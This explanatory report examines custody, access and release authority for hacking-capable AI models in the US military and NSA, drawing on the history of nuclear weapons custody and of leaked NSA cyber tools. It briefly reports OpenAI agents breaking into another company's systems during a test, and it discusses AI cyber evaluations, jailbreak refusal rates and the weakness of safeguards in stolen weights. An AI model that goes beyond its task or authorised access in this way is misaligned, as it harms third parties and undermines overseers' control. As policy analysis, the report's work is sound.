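# Who Controls the Most Dangerous AI Systems Inside a Military

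## What does it mean to place a dangerous AI capability in a command structure?

Some AI models can now find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them, with little or no human help. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want that ability to protect their own networks and break into other people's, but they have good reason to worry about losing control of it. A government that obtains such a model has to decide who possesses it, who may run it, who may approve its use against a real target, and who oversees the others. One organisation could hold all of these roles, but in the United States in 2026 several organisations divided them and sometimes clashed over how to do so.

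A single model could be put in three different places. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let only about 40 organisations use it, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quoted two unnamed sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was using it. In the first case, the model stays there. Cleared specialists would run it on closed networks, and they would need a version that writes an exploit when they ask for one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, relaying a Financial Times story, said that Anthropic had put about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model. Orders would come through the agency's own leadership under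 intelligence law, and the agency would answer to the intelligence committees of Congress if something went wrong.

If the same model moved to US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, the safeguards might hardly change, because its operators also have clearances and also need a model that attacks on request. But the orders would come down a military chain from the President and the Secretary of Defense, and a four-star officer would answer for the result. The command's budget request suggests it expects this sort of work. Its request for AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027 (Matishak, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, 2026). One level down, the Army's cyber headquarters is building AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to run, defend or attack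 networks. Its commander said in October that a human still checks all of their work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

The last place is GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's shared platform for commercial AI models. Over 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million people used it in its first nine months, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cites a still higher figure from a senior official in late September. The tools there handle planning, logistics and administration with unclassified material, so a hacking model on the platform is hypothetical. If there were one, most of the platform's users would have no training in cyber operations, and no officer would approve each request beforehand. The model's refusals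 would have to take the place of the vetting and orders used at the NSA. If a supply clerk talked the model into attacking a network, it is not obvious whether the clerk's commander, the office that runs the platform, or the company that built the model would answer for it.

### Custody, access and authority

A *hazardous capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm if someone steals the system, misuses it, or lets it act outside its orders. As an example of the last possibility, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. *Model weights* are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines without permission.

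*Model safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse dangerous requests or flag them. A supplier can loosen them for approved users, so two people running the same weights may have access to different capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, works this way. The public can use it, but at launch only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop a task halfway, even one unrelated to security. A military unit will not want such interruptions during an operation, which gives it an obvious motive to ask for looser safeguards.

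*Placement* is the decision about which organisation in a government or military is responsible for a capability. *Custody* is possession of the system and the duty to secure and account for it. *Operating access* is permission to run the system, which an organisation can have without holding the weights. *Release authority* is the power to approve a particular use.

In the hacking model example, the White House might place the model with the NSA, making the agency responsible for it, while the company keeps custody of the weights on its own servers. A Cyber Command team might have operating access, which lets it log in and run the model, but need the Secretary of Defense to approve each attack. The NSA, the company, Cyber Command and the Secretary would then each have a different role, and Congress would have a fifth, checking the others. This arrangement is hypothetical, but parts of it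 have occurred in practice. Operating access, for example, is a permission that someone else can withdraw. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some NSA users had lost access to the successor to Mythos Preview because of a decision made outside the agency.

A single agency can also hold more than one of these roles. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key part in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, and that its deputy director wants access to all of them. So an agency that uses these models for its own operations also helps to judge how dangerous they are.

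### How strong is the evidence that the hazard is real?

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable general AI models. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Each model starts with a foothold in the network and instructions to attack, and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

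In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network in the simulation The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were getting nearly to the end of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

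The improvement between April and May matters for placement because it came from a later version of the same model, and Anthropic had not announced a new one in between. A command that approves a model once and then accepts updates may become responsible for something more dangerous than what it approved.

These simulations are easier to attack than a real, well-kept network. Nobody is defending them, they lack the usual defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, and made no claim about how it would do against strong defences. The simulations AISI used for its comparison with open models a few months later had the same gaps. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations need active defenders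 for this reason. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a further argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair point against the more excitable coverage, but it is weaker evidence about a military version, because OpenAI releases its models with safeguards and a military attacker would want many of them off.

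The other main piece of evidence is a company's verdict on its own product. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The level comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

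- it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody knew about) of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's testers tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox, the sealed compartment in which a browser runs untrusted code, and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On a benchmark of 20 recent flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

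Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more restrained. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did break into a browser's JavaScript engine, but the sandbox was switched off.

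Both can be right. The targets differed, and experts led the work in OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests, which may explain most of the difference. Still, the first condition requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two in any detail. The designation is best read as OpenAI's cautious decision to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. That is enough to make access a security question for a government deciding where to put such a model. But a commander cannot infer from it how far the model would get against another state's best-defended military networks.

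Besides hacking, dangerous capabilities include helping to design a pathogen, picking targets for weapons, and advising leaders during a nuclear crisis. The Defense Department already has an AI platform for intelligence and targeting, the Maven Smart System, which UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* lists among the programmes of the department's central AI office. But most of the public record concerns hacking, probably because a laboratory can build a fake network, let a model attack it and count the steps. Nobody can safely do the same with a pathogen or a nuclear crisis, and armed forces disclose little about how they choose targets. Most of what follows therefore concerns hacking, and some of its lessons may not apply to the other capabilities.

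### The American chain of command and its two bodies of law

Under the President, the Secretary of Defense runs the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The services (the Army, the Navy and so on) recruit, train and equip people. The combatant commands use those people to run operations, each covering a region of the world or a function such as cyber. Defense agencies serve the whole department. For example, the NSA provides signals intelligence, and the Defense Information Systems Agency looks after networks. The Secretary also has a large staff for policy and technology, which includes the Super Intelligence Office, the central AI office mentioned above. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until November 2026. Its chief reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO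 Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

One officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, although they appear separately on this chart. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2018) describes this arrangement as of May 2018, when Cyber Command became a full combatant command. Moving a hacking model from one to the other may therefore leave the same person in charge, but it changes which law applies.

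Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, including their secret operations, and Title 50 covers most intelligence activities. The two differ most clearly on *covert action*, an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. For covert action, an intelligence agency needs a *finding*, a written decision by the President, and must generally notify the intelligence committees in advance. The military can conduct very similar operations as "traditional military activities", and it generally tells the armed services committees after the operation has begun. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* describes both procedures. Congress has removed most of the doubt about cyber operations by classifying clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities in the US Code.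 The Secretary of Defense briefs the defense committees on these operations every quarter.

Suppose the United States wants to use an AI model to disable a foreign government's servers without anyone learning who did it. If the NSA does this as covert action, the President has to sign a finding. If Cyber Command uses the same model against the same target as a military operation, no finding is necessary and a different set of legislators hears about it, probably afterwards.

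The divide between the two titles still matters because there are two notification tracks, and the one that applies determines who outside the executive branch can ask about an operation, and when. Some lawyers think people make too much of the divide. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) calls it a misnomer and "fully obsolete" for modern cyber operations, which mix spying with attack, and points out that the Secretary can collect intelligence under both titles. The paper is right about the Secretary's powers, and an AI model makes the mixing worse, since the same run may map a network, copy files and prepare an attack.

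### Three basic arrangements

A government can keep the capability in a *guarded unit*, a specialist organisation with vetted staff, restricted networks and its own rules. The NSA is the obvious American candidate. Loose safeguards are easier to justify there because other controls apply to the people using the capability. But everyone else who could use it has to go through the unit, and few outsiders see what the unit does.

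*General use* puts the capability into shared software for ordinary staffs and units. This arrangement relies mainly on safeguards, which sometimes fail. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts written to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring adds another layer of protection, but on a platform with a couple of million users, a few determined ones would be enough to find the gaps.

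Or a government can *divide custody* and the powers that go with it between bodies, so that one holds the weights, another runs the model and perhaps a third approves each use. No body can then misuse the capability alone, but any of them can stall its use, as those NSA users discovered in June, and after an accident each can blame the others.

One model can fall under more than one of these arrangements at once. Astra is in general use as an office assistant, but only a small group can use its hacking abilities. It therefore makes more sense to ask where each capability sits in the command structure than to ask this of the model as a whole.

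All of this assumes that the capability is scarce. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's comparison, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps. If they do, a guarded unit may be the only one with a given level of hacking skill for less than a year.

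## How did the United States divide custody of nuclear weapons?

From the end of 1946, a civilian agency held the United States' atomic bombs, rather than the armed forces that would have to drop them. By 1967 the military held every finished weapon. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an official history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), is the fullest account of the change. The government blacked out many of its numbers and place names before releasing it. The history also comes from the department that won the dispute over custody, though it quotes the losing side at length.

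### Civilian custody, 1946 to 1948

The Army ran the bomb programme during the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to a new Atomic Energy Commission with five civilian members. Congress rejected a rival bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board. Supporters of civilian control thought that scientists would cooperate more willingly with civilians and that other countries would find the arrangement less alarming. They also thought that such a powerful weapon belonged with civilians who answered directly to the President. The military got a liaison committee, and Congress set up its own joint committee to watch the programme. But the Act let the President order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it.

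The military soon asked for the bombs. In May 1948 the two sides met in New Mexico to debate this. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, said the bombs were complicated, needed constant inspection, and should stay with people who could improve them. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's atomic weapons organisation, said the weapons had to be available at once in an emergency, under a single military command. He added that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed to have handled, assembled and repaired one. The liaison committee also defined custody as accounting for the weapons, protecting, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study.

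In June the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military, and Truman refused. In his written reply, he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement, and the general world situation. Bradbury's technical argument helped keep the stockpile under civilian control. The timing may have helped too, since Truman had told Forrestal that he might reconsider the question after the autumn elections.

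### The transfers of the 1950s

By 1950 the technical argument for Commission custody no longer held, because soldiers were already doing the work. The Commission still had custody, but at one storage site its 11 employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs.

The design of the early bombs also made custody easy to divide. The capsule of nuclear material could be transported separately from the rest of the bomb, which could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. In 1950, during the Korean War, Truman let the military store the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The Commission kept the capsules in the United States, ready to be flown out.

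In April 1951 Truman approved the transfer of a small number of capsules to the military, which moved them to Guam that June. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, somehow heard about the request, called the White House, and learned that Truman had already decided. At least one member of the Commission thought its custody was by then "an empty concept". Readiness had taken priority over the Commission's custody because a commander cannot quickly use a bomb whose parts are on two sides of an ocean. The following year Truman approved a general rule. The military would hold the weapons overseas and as many at home as readiness required, the Commission would hold the rest, and the President would still make any decision to use them.

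President Eisenhower applied this rule generously. In June 1953 he sent capsules to match the parts already stored at overseas sites where the United States needed nobody's permission, and in December 1954 he approved a plan to spread weapons across bases at home and abroad. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, argued for dispersal on the grounds that commanders expected to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war and that an enemy would find a scattered stockpile harder to destroy. The stockpile grew from 56 weapons in 1948 to about 12,300 in 1959, according to the official history. The National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999) shows how widely the weapons spread.

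Eisenhower made one exception in August 1955, when he decided that weapons above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in the Commission's custody even on military bases. The Commission posted its own custodians there, and nobody could insert a capsule into one of these bombs unless a custodian approved and was present. The military complained that capsules could not move without an escort and that a civilian aboard a warship might reveal what the ship was carrying. The two sides solved this by making military commanders the Commission's custodians. A ship's captain then held the bombs on behalf of a civilian agency, so civilian custody formally continued but lost most of its purpose. In 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of all the dispersed weapons, about 82% of the stockpile.

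By 1966 the Commission was due to keep at most 1,800 weapons, about 6% of the total, and it stored them at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the military, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. Readiness was still a reason, since missiles in silos and submarines had to be ready within minutes, but this last transfer was mainly meant to avoid duplicated work.

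### What replaced the separate custodian

According to the official history, the Defense Department won custody but "was soon to lose the war for control of nuclear weapons". The trouble started in Europe, where by 1960 some allied squadrons kept two aircraft on fifteen-minute alert with American bombs attached. The executive branch said that the United States still had custody, because taking a bomb without permission would require an act of force. Chet Holifield, acting chairman of Congress's joint committee, was willing to accept this while the aircraft were on the ground, but he thought the United States lost custody once they took off. The committee also disliked a system for some missiles in which an American and an allied officer each held one launch key, so that American custody depended on a single key.

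A group from the committee toured the European sites in 1960 and recommended putting a coded lock, called a *permissive action link*, on every American weapon there. President Kennedy halted further deliveries for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, as the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies* recounts. In June 1962 he issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which ordered locks for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces.

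In an attached memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained how they would work. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon from operating until the lock received a preset number. On some bombs that were hard to refit, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needs to detonate. Self-destruct safes would hold the plugs for these bombs and for short-range missiles and artillery shells.

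Any level of command could hold the numbers to the lock, so a junior officer could have custody of a working bomb while a distant headquarters kept the means to arm it. But if headquarters gave the officer the numbers in advance, the lock would make little difference. In this report's terms, the lock can enforce a decision about release authority, but someone still has to make that decision.

Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

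- stop one deranged person from using a weapon;
- meet the legal and political requirement of American control;
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle;
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

He thought the locks would protect well against a lone individual and deter troops from unauthorised use. He left the legal question aside. He did not think any lock could fully protect a seized weapon unless the weapon also destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The programme for Europe would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it the highest national priority. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman,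 a long-range missile based in the United States, until officials had considered a feasibility report.

A lock does little to stop a technician who works inside the weapon or an officer who already knows the code. The *two-person rule* addresses this by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who doesn't understand the procedure does not count. The rule fails if both people are conspiring.

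*Personnel reliability screening* makes that less likely. Before people work with nuclear weapons, officials check their background, medical and psychological history, and any drug or alcohol problems. Supervisors and medical staff keep monitoring them afterwards, and a commander can quickly remove someone from nuclear duty without having to prove misconduct.

The old split between civilians and the military also survives in part. The Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's weapons work, designs and builds the weapons, and the military holds them. Under the 1967 agreement the Commission kept its part in quality checks, refits and the replacement of components that wear out. The designers can therefore still examine weapons that they no longer hold. (Present rules on human control of nuclear use are a separate matter, because they concern release authority.)

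### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver, whose *Guarding the guardians* recounts the history of custody, calls the underlying difficulty the always/never problem. Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they order its use and never to go off otherwise. Many measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. A coded lock makes an unauthorised explosion less likely, but a crew with valid orders can't use the weapon without the code.

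Feaver distinguishes two forms of civilian control. Under *assertive control*, civilian leaders keep the weapons out of military hands or keep some means of physically blocking their use. Under *delegative control*, they hand over weapons and authority in advance and trust military training and discipline. The Commission's custody of the weapons in 1946 was assertive. Eisenhower used delegative control in 1956 when he gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, but he still kept the largest bombs in the Commission's custody. One president can therefore favour "always" for one weapon and "never" for another. The permissive action link was a compromise in which the military had custody of the weapons but civilians could hold the code.

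### The Davy Crockett

The hardest case was the Davy Crockett, the nuclear weapon closest to ordinary soldiers. The Army began issuing it in 1961. A few soldiers could set up its small launcher on a tripod or fire it from a jeep. Its warhead exploded with the force of tens of tons of TNT, which is tiny by nuclear standards. It could reach only a few kilometres, so its users had to be near the front, where an enemy might overrun them or cut their communications.

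Wiesner's programme had no specific lock for this weapon. He wrote in the White House memo that its small size and possible forward deployment made it a particularly difficult problem. Engineers therefore had the most trouble locking the weapon most likely to end up with a junior officer in a chaotic battle. A policy review in 1961 had recommended that local commanders should not use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without authority from the President or someone he had delegated it to. A unit about to lose both its position and its weapon would find that restriction hard to follow.

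In the mid-1950s, General Gavin told Congress that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. The Army never got close to that number, and it withdrew the Davy Crockett by about 1971. No crew is known to have fired one without orders, but the history does show that a control that works in a guarded depot may not fit the unit that most needs it. A hacking model on a general platform would raise a similar difficulty, and it would have far more users and no depot to guard.

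### How far does the comparison with AI go?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call nuclear policy a satisfactory template for AI arms control. They give three reasons: the stakes are comparable, the nuclear record is the longest example of hostile powers building agreements they could verify, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The third reason supports using nuclear policy to explain AI arms control, but does little to show that the two cases are alike. The paper also concerns treaties between states rather than custody within one government.

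They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they say that private companies drive AI development, that AI is digital, and that it is developing faster than nuclear weapons did. They add that inspectors could check a missile by measuring the neutrons from its warheads, but nobody has an equally accepted test for what an AI system will do. These differences could be grounds for rejecting the comparison altogether. I think four differences matter most for custody, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

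The most obvious difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. When Truman sent capsules to Guam, they left the Commission's stores, and an officer could count them at both ends. Accounting for the weapons came first on the military's 1948 list of custodial duties, and it is the hardest of those duties to apply to AI models. Checking that the original file is still in place does not show whether someone else has a copy. The Commission could recall a bomb, but a government that has handed over a model's weights cannot be sure of getting every copy back.

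A nuclear weapon normally stays in storage, so a commander can put up with a slow and elaborate procedure for arming it. Analysts and operators may run an AI model thousands of times a day. If a senior officer had to release a code for every request, the model would be close to useless, or the officer would approve requests without reading them. A bomb also does nothing between orders, while an AI agent can go beyond its task after an authorised person has started it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's systems. Requiring a code to start them would not have prevented this. But if users reach the model through a server that the custodian controls, the custodian can record each request and cut off access within seconds. The Commission's custodians had no way to cut off access to a bomb on an aircraft in flight.

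Contractors ran much of the American nuclear complex, but the government owned the weapons, and a president could move them from one agency to another with a letter. In contrast, a company builds a frontier AI model for paying customers and may keep the weights when the government becomes a customer. This could make divided custody easier to set up, since a separate custodian exists from the start. But the company answers to its owners as well as to the law, and it can have commercial reasons to loosen limits on a capability or withhold it. Like the Commission, with its 11 employees among 500 soldiers, a company could also keep formal custody but have little left to control if military staff adapt, run and maintain the model.

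The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI models is weakest on theft. A permissive action link is part of the weapon, so a thief who takes the bomb must still defeat the lock, though Wiesner would not promise that the lock would hold. No equivalent lock is known to survive the theft of usable model weights. Encryption protects a stolen file only while the thief lacks the key, and a model's trained refusals are stored in the weights, which the thief can alter. Technical protection therefore has to stop the weights from being stolen. The two-person rule and personnel screening carry over better, because a government can apply them to the administrators who can reach the weights much as it does to the crews who handle a bomb.

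## How have offensive cyber tools been held, used and lost?

Offensive cyber tools are a closer precedent for AI models than nuclear weapons are. Like a model's weights, a hacking tool is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Most tools depend on a software flaw and stop working against customers who install the maker's fix. Their holders therefore have a reason to use them soon, whereas a nuclear weapon can be stored for decades. Spies and soldiers also want the same tools, because breaking into a network to read its files takes most of the same steps as breaking in to wreck it.

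The United States gave much of this work to the NSA. The agency's best-known hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, was founded in 1997 to break into the hardest foreign targets. The NSA dropped the name in 2016 and spread the staff across the agency. The NSA's director re-formed the unit in 2026 and planned a much larger budget for it from October, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report.

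### One officer for two organisations

In 2009 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which absorbed one task force that defended military networks and another that attacked foreign ones. It was part of Strategic Command at first, and it relied on the NSA for people and equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress authorised its promotion in 2016, and it became a full combatant command in 2018. It shares a headquarters site and a leader with the NSA, an arrangement that officials originally meant to be temporary, according to MeriTalk. General Joshua Rudd has led both since March 2026 and answers to both the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Cyber Command and the NSA also set up a joint AI task force in 2026.

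Supporters of joint leadership mostly argue that it allows faster action. Lieutenant General William Hartman, who held both posts temporarily before Rudd, told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that the arrangement let him act quickly and run increasingly precise operations. A 2022 study sponsored by the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence concluded that having two leaders would cost more and protect the country less decisively. However, some of the strongest public support comes from officers who have held the job, and the Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of a study from outside the two organisations' departments.

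The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* reports objections to the joint post. Some people in the intelligence world think Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources. Others dislike having a serving officer run the world's largest spy agency, or think that nobody can do both jobs well. Intelligence and military uses of the tools also conflict. An intelligence officer with quiet access to a foreign network wants to keep it for years, while a commander may want to use it once to shut the network down, which would reveal how the Americans got in. A joint leader can settle such a dispute quickly, but the losing side then has no separate chief to take its case higher.

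Congress has made it hard to separate Cyber Command from the NSA. The 2016 law requires the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to certify jointly that a split would not harm Cyber Command's performance, as ExecutiveGov reported. It also lists what the command must first have of its own, including infrastructure, trained people and cyber weapons. President Obama signed the law but objected to these conditions because he thought the executive should decide how to organise its own cyber forces. In 2022 Congress also required yearly briefings on the relationship until 2028, according to Axios' *Lawmakers force NSA and Cyber Command to weigh divorce* (2022).

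Donald Trump's advisers planned a split before his second term, but his administration quietly dropped the idea in 2025. The Record's sources said senior officials expected to need up to three years to take the arrangement apart and another three to put the organisations back together. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* explains that the defence act for 2026 then barred the department from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the commander's responsibilities.

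Cyber Command is gaining more control over its equipment. A 2022 law, printed with the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, created an office inside the command to run its main weapons programmes, fit offensive tools into them, and take over the services' share of the work by the end of 2027. Cyber Command and the NSA may therefore keep one leader while their stocks of tools become more separate.

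### How approval moved down the chain

In October 2012 Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order that Edward Snowden leaked the following year. The directive, formally titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, separated *cyber collection* (secretly entering a system to gather intelligence) from operations that disrupt or destroy something. It did not change the rules for ordinary collection. The President had to specifically approve any operation likely to have "significant consequences", which included loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. This first safeguard depended on someone with an interest in the answer, because the head of the agency that wanted to run the operation judged whether it was likely to have such consequences.

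Below the President, a working group of officials from several departments considered policy questions about disruptive operations. It had no operational role and passed unresolved disputes up to a committee of deputies, then to one of cabinet members. Agencies had to weigh, among other things, the risk of retaliation, the loss of intelligence, and the precedent an attack would set for other states. They also generally needed the consent of any country where the effects would occur, except in self-defence, in military action the President had approved, or when he waived the requirement.

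Even in 2012, the Secretary of Defense could act without the President's prior approval in an emergency. The action had to be necessary to prevent imminent loss of life or lasting damage to vital functions, and network defence or law enforcement had to be too weak or too slow. The action also had to be limited, non-lethal in intent and unlikely to cause significant consequences, and the Secretary had to report it to the President as soon as feasible.

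In August 2018 President Trump replaced this system with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is still classified. A Joint Staff official cited by the Congressional Research Service said that it sped up coordination by delegating authority over a particular mission's cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense. The department's chief lawyer described "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive military operations, according to MeriTalk. As far as outsiders can tell, the Secretary can now approve operations within a mission without taking each one through the older process. Congress first saw the memorandum more than a year after it took effect. Representative Jim Langevin, who had pressed to see it, said after reading it that he was more confident in its checks, but the public cannot test his judgment. Also in August 2018, Congress amended the U.S. Code so that its section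 on clandestine military cyber activities covers those directed by either the President or the Secretary.

In August 2026, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) created a programme in which vetted private American firms break into the systems of foreign criminal groups, and can disrupt or destroy those systems, on the government's behalf. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both review each operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. A firm that goes beyond its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.

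*Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's analysis, compares the memorandum's approval process with the military's 2018 process. The two arrangements differ more in who holds the tools. Under the new programme, a company can hold and operate them while the government keeps release authority. The memorandum calls for secure premises and screened staff, and provides for an optional bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The public text has no rule for tracking copies of tools, although a classified annex may have one.

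### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a set of NSA hacking tools online and offered to auction more. The tools attacked firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network, and one used a flaw in Cisco's firewalls that the company had not known about. The newest files dated from 2013, so the NSA had probably lost them about three years before the public saw them.

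The most damaging release came on 14 April 2017. It included EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files and printers over a network. An attacker could send specially built messages to a vulnerable computer and run programs on it without needing a password or the owner to click on anything. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft.

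Many organisations had not installed the fix by 12 May, when somebody released WannaCry. This program encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them. Each infected machine searched for other vulnerable machines and used EternalBlue to infect them, so the attackers did not have to choose their victims. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. A security researcher slowed it within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The American government later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers also used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world.

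Microsoft's fix at least limited the damage, because it protected any computer that had installed it, no matter how many people had a copy of the tool. A stolen AI model would be harder to neutralise, because whoever had it could use it to look for another flaw after each fix.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the files. Investigators did find two people who had taken large amounts of secret material home. Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA, kept what prosecutors estimated was about 50 terabytes in his house and car for years. Nghia Pho, a TAO developer, took classified files home between 2010 and 2015. Both went to prison, but prosecutors never publicly tied either man to the leak. Both had clearances and removed material for years before investigators noticed, so the NSA evidently did not have a reliable account of where its copies were.

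### Whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

EternalBlue also raised the question of why the NSA had not told Microsoft about the flaw sooner. The government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, which began under Obama. An agency that finds an unknown flaw has reason both to report it, so that the maker can protect everyone, including Americans, and to keep it for breaking into foreign networks. The White House first published the rules in November 2017, and Dark Reading (2017) connected the demand for openness to the Shadow Brokers. *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* (Henderson, 2017) describes a 14-page charter that followed months of internal review.

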